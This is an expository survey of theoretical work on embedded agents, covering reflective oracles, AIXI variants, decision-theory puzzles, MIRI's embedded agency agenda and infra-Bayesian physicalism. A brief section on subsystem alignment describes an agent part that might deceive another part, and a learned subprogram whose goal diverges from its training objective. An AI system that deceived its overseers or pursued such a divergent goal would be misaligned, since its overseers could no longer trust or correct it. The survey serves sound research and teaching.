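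The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never finishes. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.5 and no for thresholds above 0.7. In Wyeth and colleagues' version of the definition, it behaves as if the program's probability of outputting 1 were a particular number in between, such as 0.6. Another program can find this number by asking about 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625, and so on, without running the first one. The oracle thus fills in the missing probability that makes Solomonoff's distribution a semimeasure, which removes the gap that could be read as the agent's death.

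It isn't obvious that any oracle can obey the rules for all programs at once, since changing one answer changes the behaviour of many programs, and their behaviour determines which answers are allowed. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a consistent set of answers exists, much as John Nash proved that games have equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

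### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein and colleagues replace the programs in Solomonoff's mixture with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. Their predictor picks one of these programs at random, favouring short ones, and keeps it with the probability that the program assigns to the data so far. Otherwise it starts over. Once it keeps a program, it outputs that program's next bit. These steps need only coin flips and oracle queries, so the predictor is itself one of the programs in its mixture.

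A difficult test for the predictor is an environment that computes which bit the predictor assigns the lower probability and outputs that bit. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that somebody could do this to a real predictor. They prove that their predictor converges to perfect predictions in every environment that an oracle program can produce, including this one, where the perfect prediction gives each bit a probability of one half.

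Reflective AIXI chooses actions in the same way. Suppose it expects a total reward of 0.7 from action $\alpha$ and 0.4 from action $\beta$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program can encode the comparison by outputting 1 with probability $(1+0.7-0.4)/2=0.65$. The agent queries the oracle on whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and takes $\alpha$ if the answer is yes. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random. The agent needs only the oracle to make its choice, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain copies of it.

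Matching pennies shows how two reflective AIXIs can make consistent predictions about each other. Each agent shows heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If the first agent expected the second to show heads with probability 0.6, it would always show heads. The second would predict this and always show tails, so the first agent's prediction would be wrong. Their beliefs are consistent only if each expects the other to show heads half the time. Both are then indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle breaks the tie at random so that each shows heads half the time. AIXI's formula never requires it to randomize, so the randomness in this game comes from the oracle.

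Reflective oracles answer part of Bensinger's twin argument, since they let an agent have a complete model of its twin. They also repair the coverage argument in the case where it failed, that of the magnet that erases part of the robot's memory. No program in AIXI's mixture can run AIXI on a shortened record, but a program with a reflective oracle can run reflective AIXI on one. After the magnet, such a program could ignore the agent's actions and use those of the copy with the shortened record instead. Reflective AIXI could therefore predict the consequences correctly, although its formula would still compute its future choices as if it had its full record.

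### Computing the oracle and learning to play

The proof that reflective oracles exist doesn't give a way to compute one. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one is limit computable. One can stop the approximating program at any time and take its current answer, but can't tell whether that answer is final.

Leike and Hutter had proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI is not limit computable, so the agent that includes agents like itself among its hypotheses is easier to compute than AIXI. The reflective oracle eases AIXI's difficulty with silent programs because it can fill in the missing probability in any consistent way, and it eases the difficulty with nearly equal actions because it can break exact ties at random. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated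 approach to embeddedness, because it also suggests a way to approximate AIXI.

A grain of truth guarantees good predictions, but an agent can predict well and still never try the best action. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore use Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to its current weight, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for some time, and then picks again. The randomness makes it explore more than an ordinary Bayesian agent. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that if all the agents do this, their strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy.

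The 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 paper, argues that the earlier work did not correctly solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned Bayesian players rather than Thompson samplers. It proves that Bayesian players of a known, infinitely repeated game also converge to an approximate equilibrium. The paper extends the oracle from two symbols to any finite number, and allows actions and percepts to use separate sets of symbols. In its theorem about unknown games, the players don't even know at the start that they have opponents.

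These results are compatible with earlier theorems by the economist John Nachbar, who showed that players in many repeated games can't both learn to predict each other and always have a good response available. Nachbar's theorems assume that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that only picks actions the random one might pick. Wyeth and colleagues' class breaks this assumption because it contains a strategy that consults the oracle about a different program in each round and does the opposite of what that program would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore eventually does something that this one never would.

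Dean Foster and Peyton Young prove another impossibility result by adding a tiny random amount to each reward. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same, and with the added amounts they almost never are. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class does not allow such arbitrary amounts, and that the oracle can adjust the missing probabilities until the two values are exactly equal. This defends the theorem, but it makes the agreement between the players depend on a very delicate adjustment.

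The players also have to share one oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and each can keep left or right. One reflective oracle may be consistent with both keeping left, and another with both keeping right. If the drivers consult different oracles, each will wrongly be sure that the other will make the same choice, and they will crash. Later experience may not correct them, because neither driver's hypotheses have to include strategies that depend on the other driver's oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for separate agents, though they think it reasonable for one agent's beliefs about itself and its environment.

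### Self-AIXI

An agent can also be uncertain about its own policy. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI to explain a technique that works well in practice. Game-playing programs such as MuZero search through possible futures and train a neural network to predict the moves that the search recommends, which makes later searches shorter. Self-AIXI goes further and replaces AIXI's search entirely with predictions of its own behaviour.

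Self-AIXI has a mixture $\xi$ of possible environments, like AIXI, and a second mixture $\zeta$ of possible policies, which it updates as it watches itself act. After history $h$ it chooses

$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a\,Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

Here $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the reward Self-AIXI expects from taking action $a$ now, if $\xi$ produces the percepts and $\zeta$ produces all its later actions. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action in every later cycle, but Self-AIXI maximizes only over the present action and predicts its later ones.

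Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's if the class of policies it considers includes its own. This realizability assumption, a "grain of truth" about the agent itself, is hard to satisfy because Self-AIXI's policy depends on a mixture over the class, so adding the policy to the class changes the mixture and therefore the policy. Catt and colleagues left the choice of class to later work. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues found that the class of all policies computable by programs with a reflective oracle is suitable.

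The theorem also needs an assumption that Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy". Wyeth (2025) argues in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that requiring this essentially assumes the conclusion. In his example, an agent on an island can easily swim to a better one, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The better island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.6 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI jumps in because it assumes it will swim. Self-AIXI jumps only if it gives itself more than a 60% chance of swimming. If it is less confident, it stays and never learns that it would have swum.

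Whether Self-AIXI jumps can also depend on whether it treats the jump as evidence about itself. Suppose it considers three policies:

| Policy | Prior weight | Chance of jumping | Once in the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 0.8 | 0 | sinks |
| Bold | 0.1 | 1 | swims |
| Confused | 0.1 | 0.5 | sinks |

If the agent uses the prior weights, the chance of swimming after a jump is only 0.1, so it stays. Conditioning on the jump changes the weights, because the timid policy never jumps and the confused policy jumps only half the time. The bold and confused policies then have weights in the ratio 0.1 to 0.05, so the chance of swimming is two thirds and the agent jumps.

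An agent that counts the jump as evidence follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause. According to Wyeth and colleagues, one equation in the Self-AIXI paper leaves the latest action out of the evidence. They think this was probably a mistake, because it conflicts with the rest of the paper.

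Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the off-policy assumption by making Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability. On the island, it would sooner or later jump and see itself swim. They prove that the modified agent eventually comes within a small margin of optimal behaviour. However, their criterion compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. If a random step takes the agent off a cliff, no policy can do better from there, so the agent counts as optimal. The theorem is therefore less reassuring for an agent that can be destroyed than for one that can always recover.

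Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of the two agents in five small environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two. These tests concern how much computation planning takes, and they don't show what happens when an environment contains or alters the agent.

Self-AIXI is still dualist because it treats its policy and its environment as independent. Its prior weight for each policy-environment pair is the policy's weight times the environment's weight, so learning which policy it has tells the agent nothing about which environment it is in. Physical agents often learn about the world from their own behaviour. A robot that notices itself making foolish mistakes has evidence of radiation nearby, and a robot that knows it came off an assembly line can use its own habits to predict those of its neighbours. Wyeth and Hutter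 removed the independence assumption in joint AIXI.

### Joint AIXI

Because joint AIXI predicts its whole history as one sequence, it explains actions and percepts by the same rules. Let $\nu_i$ be a hypothesis about the whole sequence, with prior weight $w_i$, and let $\xi_U$ be the mixture of all such hypotheses. After history $h$ and action $a$, joint AIXI gives percept $e$ the probability

$$\xi_U(e\mid ha)=\sum_i\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}\;\nu_i(e\mid ha)$$

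The fraction is the hypothesis's current weight, which includes the probability that the hypothesis gave to the agent's actions. Suppose two hypotheses with equal weight give a left turn probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. If the agent turns left, the first becomes three times as likely as the second. Under AIXI's mixture, the weights would stay equal until the next percept arrived.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in what may be the simplest environment that responds to actions. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same bit as a reward. If the agent chooses 1, 0, 0, 1, the sequence of alternating actions and rewards is 11000011. A person would learn the rule after a few cycles, and so would AIXI, because the program that repeats the latest action is very short. If that program has a weight of $2^{-10}$, the probability that AIXI gives to all the percepts so far never falls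 below $2^{-10}$, whatever actions the agent takes.

Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter apply a theorem that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved for sequence prediction in 2011. For some sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it, the probability that the universal distribution assigns to the copied bit keeps falling below some fixed level, such as 0.9. After $n$ lapses, the probability of all the copied bits together is at most $0.9^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. An adversary who chose joint AIXI's actions could therefore prevent it from ever fully learning that its percepts copy its actions.

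But joint AIXI can still learn the environment if it normalizes its predictions, which means dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of them all:

$$\hat\xi_U(e\mid ha)=\frac{\xi_U(e\mid ha)}{\sum_{e'}\xi_U(e'\mid ha)}$$

Suppose that after action 1 the mixture gives percept 1 a probability of 0.88 and percept 0 a probability of 0.001. The missing 0.119 belongs to programs that print the history up to this action and nothing more. After normalization, percept 1's probability is 0.88/0.881, or about 0.999. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in any deterministic environment in their class, the normalized probability of the correct percept approaches 1 no matter who chooses the actions, as long as the history never ends.

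Together, the two theorems show that joint AIXI's mistake in the copying environment is to keep assigning too much probability to the history ending right after its action. The adversary does not make it expect the wrong reward, because the normalized prediction approaches certainty and the probability of the wrong bit must therefore approach zero even without normalization. The missing probability does not approach zero. If it is interpreted as the probability of death, joint AIXI never becomes nearly certain that it will survive its latest action.

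The positive theorem does not establish how long learning takes, whereas AIXI's theory includes bounds on total error. It also covers only deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to random ones, but they leave the question open.

Neither theorem settles what happens when joint AIXI chooses its own actions. The sequences that defeat it are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one. In the copying environment it would probably do well, because only choosing 1 is rewarding. If it settled on 1, the rest of the history would be all ones, and the universal distribution predicts any computable sequence well. In a richer environment its actions might remain complicated. An ordinary predictor can rely on a theorem that applies when something in its mixture generates the data. Joint AIXI's actions come from a maximization that its mixture need not contain,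 so the theorem doesn't apply to its history. Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee to replace it, so they assume the worst about the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter also found a mixture that avoids the failure, though they mention it as an aside and do not develop an agent from it. The mixture takes each hypothesis about the whole sequence, discards its predictions of actions, and keeps its predictions of percepts given the actions. It then mixes these predictions and updates the hypotheses' weights only on percepts. It gives any percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability they have under AIXI's mixture, and at least a fixed fraction of the probability they have under joint AIXI's. It therefore learns the copying environment whatever the actions are. Some of its hypotheses still treat actions as evidence, but they keep their weight only if they predict percepts well.

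### Predicting one's own later actions

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth combines joint AIXI with reflective oracles and Self-AIXI's one-step maximization. He calls the result self-reflective AIXI. The variants differ in three respects:

| Agent | Are its actions evidence about the world? | What it expects to choose its later actions | Is it among its own hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | no | its own maximization | no |
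| Reflective AIXI | no | its own maximization | yes |
| Self-AIXI | no | a learned model of its policy | yes, with a suitable policy class |
| Joint AIXI | yes | its own maximization | no |
| Self-reflective AIXI | yes | its prediction of the whole history | yes |

The difference between Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI is small. Wyeth shows that when both use the same reflective oracle, the probabilities they give to any history differ by at most a constant factor. If the factor is $2^{20}$, their total log losses differ by at most 20 bits. Self-AIXI can therefore come close to learning that its behaviour and its environment are connected, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that they are not. For Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI, which has no oracle, the copying environment rules out any such constant.

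Self-reflective AIXI can also learn that something may change its choices. Wyeth's example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation can flip bits in its computer. Suppose a radioactive room is worth 5 points if the robot behaves properly and −10 if it misbehaves, and the robot has misbehaved on 40% of its visits. AIXI would expect 5 points from the next visit, because it plans to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its behaviour from its record and expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so it stays out. This addresses the assumption that nothing overwrites the policy, which the earlier reflective agents had kept.

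The drawback is that self-reflective AIXI no longer takes for granted that it will carry out its plans, so it may refuse to jump into the water because it isn't sure it will swim. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in its future choices would still act almost optimally. He later added a note saying that the proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. He also doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

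Self-reflective AIXI also copes badly with a fault that always swaps two of its actions. AIXI can adapt to such a fault because its record contains the action it chose, but in Wyeth's model the record contains the action the robot performed. An agent that has learned that $a_1$ is the best action to perform keeps selecting $a_1$, and the fault keeps turning it into $a_2$. Wyeth finds this acceptable, arguing that a decision theory should say which action the agent wants to perform if it has control.

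An agent that read its own source code might become almost certain of its next action, and would then have to judge the alternatives using histories it considers very unlikely. The calculation never divides by zero, because the mixture gives every finite history a nonzero probability. Wyeth leaves open how the agent would behave as those probabilities become extremely small.

### Cooperation between similar agents

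*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser, Hutter and others, applies the same ideas to groups of agents. An agent's hypotheses, called "universes", describe how the agent and its surroundings, including other agents, develop together. Reflective oracles again provide the grain of truth. Because the agent predicts its actions and percepts jointly, it can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose.

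Suppose two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma once. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that expects its twin to make the same choice with probability $s$ expects $3s$ points from cooperating and $s+5(1-s)=5-4s$ from defecting. It cooperates if $s$ is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Reflective AIXI can model its twin just as well, but it doesn't treat its own action as evidence of what its twin will do. Defecting is worth more whatever fixed probability it gives to its twin's cooperation, so it defects and both twins get 1 point.

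A simplicity prior gives the agent some reason to expect other agents to resemble it. If each agent's program takes 500 bits and an instruction to reuse a program takes 10, specifying two agents in a universe takes about 510 bits if they are copies and about 1,000 if they run two particular unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They conclude that reasoning from similarity follows from Occam's razor and is not an extra assumption.

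The theorem about similarity does not show that cooperation is rational. A defender of causal decision theory can accept that the twins will probably make the same choice and still recommend defecting, because one twin's choice does not cause the other's. This disagreement is about how an agent should use its predictions, so no amount of evidence about the twins would settle it. The grain-of-truth result does not determine which of two agents with equally good predictions acts better.

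Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. They also define an embedded equilibrium, in which the agents respond to how similar they really are, but the convergence result doesn't cover it. An agent could thus keep a false belief about what would follow from an action it never takes.

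Self-reference also arises for an agent that has no model of the world. Kim and Lee's AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each action directly from past experience, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. That total depends on what AIQI will do later, so its hypotheses need a grain of truth about its own policy. AIXI avoids this problem because it computes its later actions and only has to predict the environment. AIQI still exchanges actions and percepts through fixed channels, so an agent can need a model of itself without otherwise being embedded. Kim and Lee also solve this self-reference problem with a reflective oracle.

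### Unlimited computation

All of these agents have unlimited time to think. Even the limit-computable oracle's answers can take arbitrarily long to settle, and the agent's world has to pause until they do. Wyeth points out that in a universe with bounded computation every agent is bounded too, so a theory of unbounded embedded agents could be a "theory of nothing". He still thinks the theory is worth pursuing, because some problems of embeddedness, such as corrupted source code, seem to have little to do with a lack of computing power.

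Other problems do depend on whether the agent's computing power is limited. An unbounded agent has no use for a calculator or a notepad, so a theory of such agents can't explain when a real agent should use one. The theory also can't explain how a chess program should predict a rival of the same size that it doesn't have time to simulate in full. The program has to be uncertain about the result of a calculation even though it knows every step. Fallenstein and colleagues expect real systems to need this kind of uncertainty about mathematical facts whenever they predict each other. A reflective oracle removes that need by supplying the answer.

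## The case for a new theory of embedded agency

MIRI researchers helped invent reflective oracles, but some of them thought a theory of agents inside the world should start with the limits on computation that these oracles remove. These researchers wanted a new theory rather than another variant of AIXI.

### From the anvil to a research programme

The programme grew out of a narrow complaint, Yudkowsky's worry that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head. In posts from 2013 and 2014, including *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger developed this worry into an argument about induction. At that stage the critics mainly wanted a better theory of belief, with a prior suited to a reasoner that is itself a physical process.

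Nate Soares of MIRI returned to the subject in a 2015 technical report, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. MIRI's technical agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, covered the wider task of building a system that people can trust to help with their goals. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, then combined the two concerns under the name "embedded agency". They began a series of posts with *Embedded Agents* on 29 October 2018 and published the series as a paper, *Embedded Agency*, in February 2019. Its reading list places Soares's 2015 report under world-models.

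By then, naturalized induction was one item on a much longer list of problems. Demski and Garrabrant also doubted Bensinger's remedy, bridge hypotheses. They mentioned it as one possible design but asked whether it was the right structure, since it is "certainly not how we imagine babies learning". Each hypothesis would describe the world as if from outside, which they found strange for an agent that lives inside it.

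### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain the problem with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and he is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

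AIXI is the mathematical version of Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant admit to using it as "a bit of a foil", but they also admire it because it makes them feel that they really understand how Alexei works. They want to understand Emmy equally well. They do not object that AIXI is impossible to run, and they compare themselves to a theorist whose abstract model annoys a programmer because no computer could execute it.

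Emmy's situation raises four overlapping problems, called decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. *Embedded Agency* surveys these problems informally and does not prove that AIXI fails. Six years later, Wyeth and Hutter still described AIXI's failures as "commonly asserted" when they set out to prove some of them.

### Decision theory without a free input

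AIXI's formula treats the world as a function from actions to percepts, and the "arg max" compares the results of different actions. For Emmy, an embedded agent, her own action is another fact about the world she is reasoning about. If she knows that she will turn left, the probability of turning right is zero, so the conditional expected value of turning right is zero divided by zero. AIXI avoids this problem because its mixture $\xi$ doesn't assign probabilities to actions.

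The five-and-ten problem shows how self-knowledge can lead an agent badly wrong. An agent that knows its own source code and the rules of its small world must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get $x$ dollars, and if I take the ten I get $y$ dollars". If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

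Let $S$ be the statement "if I take the five I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten I get 0". If $S$ has a proof and the agent finds it, the agent takes the five. The first half of $S$ is then true because the five is worth 5 dollars, and the second half is true because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So if $S$ is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this by reading its own code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$. A proof of $S$ therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five, so more thought does not correct the error.

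A little uncertainty about the hardware often doesn't help either. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and thinks that only a cosmic ray striking its circuits could send it right. It will judge the right path by what would happen to an agent with damaged circuits. Occasional random actions, like those of Kim and Lee's agent, give an agent experience of the alternatives, but they can also mislead it. Suppose an agent applies to be a security guard and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may overlook one random theft, so the agent would conclude from its experiments that stealing is profitable, even though the interviewer would reject an agent with a settled policy of stealing.

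People who know they will take the ten can still easily see that the five would be worse. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something nobody has yet formalized. The problem looks easy on paper because whoever writes it down has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. It is less clear that this counts against AIXI, which takes the ten without difficulty. AIXI's dualism hides a problem that a new theory would have to solve, because the problem arises once a theory stops treating the agent's action as a free input. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI also runs into a version of it.

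### Did updateless decision theory already solve it?

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to before seeing any evidence. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars, so she wants $p$ to be small. Bob loses least by stating his true belief, and he is good at reasoning about Alice.

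Suppose that Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, $p$ is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, so her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, $p$ is always one half and she always loses 25 cents. An agent that updates on its card shows a low one, whereas an updateless agent keeps it hidden.

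In 2014, a commenter on one of Bensinger's posts, who had attended two MIRI workshops on decision theory, suggested that the problem Bensinger described was already solved. The commenter argued that mathematical facts have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies that no physical computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. An algorithm's output is also a mathematical fact, and it has consequences wherever a machine runs the algorithm. On this view, an agent can consider what would follow, in each universe it cares about, if its algorithm produced a certain output, and it needs no separate hypothesis linking its experiences to its hardware.

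Another commenter applied the idea to the anvil. An updateless agent looks through its models of the world for structures that depend on its output. It predicts that dropping the anvil would destroy many of them, so it does something else unless its preferences are very strange. By the same reasoning, it would see the value of building a faster copy of itself.

Yudkowsky agreed that the theory might supply part of the bridge, but he would not call it a full solution. He listed what remained:

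- which universes the agent should consider, and with what prior weights
- how the agent identifies the processes inside a universe that carry out its own computation
- how it reasons with a map that is smaller than the territory
- how it modifies itself, given that it is made of parts

Yudkowsky also listed the problem of how an agent can learn without a fixed boundary around its senses. The commenter thought the theory didn't need to handle this, because a preprocessor could convert the agent's sensory data into a digital format. Yudkowsky then asked how the agent would cope with a new sensor, since his version of the theory selected a rule that maps sensory inputs to actions. Treating the upgraded agent as a successor with different inputs would only replace this problem with another, because nobody knew how an agent could trust its successors.

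They also disagreed about what counts as a solution. The commenter thought it was enough to reduce a problem to one that researchers would have to solve anyway, such as uncertainty about mathematical facts. Yudkowsky thought this had at most reduced one aspect of a large problem to another unsolved problem. Bensinger said that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or brings some insight.

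The commenter made it plausible that a theory of embedded agents can do without separate bridge hypotheses. But answering Yudkowsky's second question requires much of what bridge hypotheses were supposed to provide, and his third also applies to the card game. Alice's earlier self can commit wisely because it knows every card in the deck, but a real agent meets possibilities its earlier self never thought of. The earlier self also has the harder task, because with 4 actions and 10 possible observations, it must choose among $4^{10}$, or about a million, rules for responding. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the theory gives this larger search to the less capable self.

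### An agent smaller than its world

AIXI's learning guarantees require a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent must assign the true environment a nonzero prior probability. "Embedded Agency" uses the example of Emmy, an agent who is part of the world she reasons about. Emmy cannot hold a complete model of her world, because it would have to include a complete model of Emmy. This problem is the best argument for developing a new theory instead of modifying AIXI.

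An agent can store a short description of a world much larger than itself. Demski and Garrabrant grant that it might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions and still work out the consequences only very roughly. But Bayesian learning requires calculating what each hypothesis predicts. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that the next percept will be the trillionth decimal digit of pi, a rival predicts a random digit, and the percept is 7. The agent should multiply the first hypothesis's odds by ten if the trillionth digit is 7 and discard the hypothesis if it isn't, but it can't tell which to do until it has calculated the digit.

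A learner can predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis even if the true world isn't among its hypotheses. AIXI has this guarantee relative to every computable predictor, so Demski and Garrabrant don't claim that it assumes a computable world. But without the true world among its hypotheses, a learner loses other guarantees, and its beliefs may never settle. Suppose a learner believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, when the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After ten more heads than tails, the learner favours 60% by about 58 to 1. Later the tails catch up and the odds reverse, and they keep reversing forever. Such a learner may also misjudge hidden quantities and causes. The existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

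Reflective oracles do not remove this limit, because every agent in that theory has unlimited processing power and knows all the consequences of its beliefs. A theory of such agents can explain why reflective AIXI is well designed, but it cannot be used to judge whether a robot with a few gigabytes of memory is. The two camps therefore use "embedded" differently. Reflective AIXI is embedded in the sense that it is among its own hypotheses, while Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agents are by definition smaller than their environment. Orseau and Ring's space-time model allows small agents, but Demski and Garrabrant object that it relies on a super-intelligent designer who chooses the agent from outside the world.

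Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious way to treat mathematics like any other unknown, which is to give each statement a probability and update on every new proof. No computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so a reasoner has no correct hypothesis to converge on, and its beliefs swing wildly as the proofs come in. The classical standard for a reasoner's beliefs is that no series of bets should guarantee it a loss. *Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, proposes a weaker standard that considers only bets based on what can be calculated quickly. Demski and Garrabrant call this an early attempt at a counterpart of Solomonoff induction that covers mathematical uncertainty.

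A small agent must also think about objects such as tables and chairs, because it cannot track every atom. Its goals may then refer to things that are missing from its best physical theory. An agent told to keep a warehouse full of crates needs a way to translate that goal when it adopts a model that contains only particles. Demski and Garrabrant call this an ontological crisis.

A defender of AIXI could attribute all these problems to limited computing power, which AIXI leaves out by design. Demski and Garrabrant answer that AIXI helps explain the part of real agency that resembles Bayesian updating over a good enough set of hypotheses, but that embedded agents also face problems "different in kind". The pi example supports them, because faster hardware would produce the digit sooner, but the agent would still need a rule for what to believe until then. The example doesn't settle whether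 such rules have an exact ideal form.

### Trusting a later self

Robust delegation is the problem an agent faces without AIXI's assumption that the same maximizer, with the same goal, will make every later choice. Bayesian updating keeps an agent's later actions consistent with its earlier plans. An embedded agent has to learn in other ways, so its later self may work against its earlier one. Learning, upgrading itself and building a successor are all versions of this problem.

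Demski and Garrabrant want an account of how an agent can trust a smarter successor without predicting what it will do. A traveller shows this kind of trust when she plans the route to a new city but leaves each turn of the wheel to her later self. A Bayesian agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs can trust only a successor whose policy it could have worked out itself. Everitt and colleagues' theorem that realistic agents keep their goals doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. Existing results on this kind of trust cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop looking once they find an option that is good enough.

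An agent that delegates must also state its goal, and a powerful successor will magnify any error in that statement. To limit the damage, Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which draws plans from a source that the designer trusts and picks at random among the best few. If plans from this source are overrated by 0.01 on average, picking from the top 10% keeps the expected error below $0.01/0.1=0.1$. Picking from the top 1% raises the limit to 1, which gives no protection if values run from 0 to 1. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are limited in the same way.

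### Parts with aims of their own

AIXI chooses each action by a single exact calculation, but an embedded agent has to assemble its thinking from simpler parts. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping those parts from working against one another. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to measure its success. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, deceiving the first may be easier for it than succeeding.

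The troublesome part can arise without the designers intending it. A wide enough search for programs that do a task well may find a program that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. If the outer search rewards good pizza, the program it finds may have the goal of kneading dough. The two goals lead to the same behaviour in the cases that the search checked, but may lead to different behaviour in new ones.

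AIXItl avoids this problem by using formal proofs and an exhaustive search through roughly $2^l$ candidate programs. An agent that must think quickly has time for neither. The problem has less to do with the boundary between agent and world than the others do, since a chess program with perfectly reliable inputs and outputs could have it too.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Kosoy and Appel's formal attempt at the problem that Bensinger had left informal. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, their method for learning in cases where the true world is not among the hypotheses. Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, explained both theories to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

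An ordinary hypothesis gives every event a probability, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case across the set. Suppose an agent sees a stream of bits and has a good theory of only the even-numbered ones. A Bayesian who treats the odd bits as fair coin flips would accept a bet that wins 3 points on a 1 and loses 2 on a 0, expecting to gain 0.5. If only a third of the odd bits are 1s, the Bayesian loses a third of a point per bet on average. According to Kosoy, the mistake about the odd bits can also prevent the Bayesian from learning the pattern in the even ones.

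An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probability distributions that allows any behaviour in the odd bits. It declines the bet, and it is guaranteed to do at least as well as its worst case over the set, provided that the set contains the true distribution. The drawback is that the agent is cautious, and would also decline if two thirds of the odd bits were 1s.

Physicalism adds a new account of what a hypothesis describes. Kosoy objects that AIXI's hypotheses must predict what the camera shows, so even simple physics needs a long translation into pixels. Predicting pixels also gives some absurd theories short descriptions. On one such theory, the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. AIXI needs only a few extra bits to express this, because "all pixels black" is a simple condition on its percepts. A physicist would have to describe one particular camera and the towel someone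 might throw over it, which could take thousands of bits. The absurd theory and the sensible one make the same predictions until something first covers the camera.

Kosoy also told Filan that a Cartesian agent cannot reason about evolution or cosmology, because nothing before its first percept is defined for it. This claim goes too far, since AIXI's programs can simulate a planet's whole history before they output the first percept. Her point about which hypotheses count as simple is stronger.

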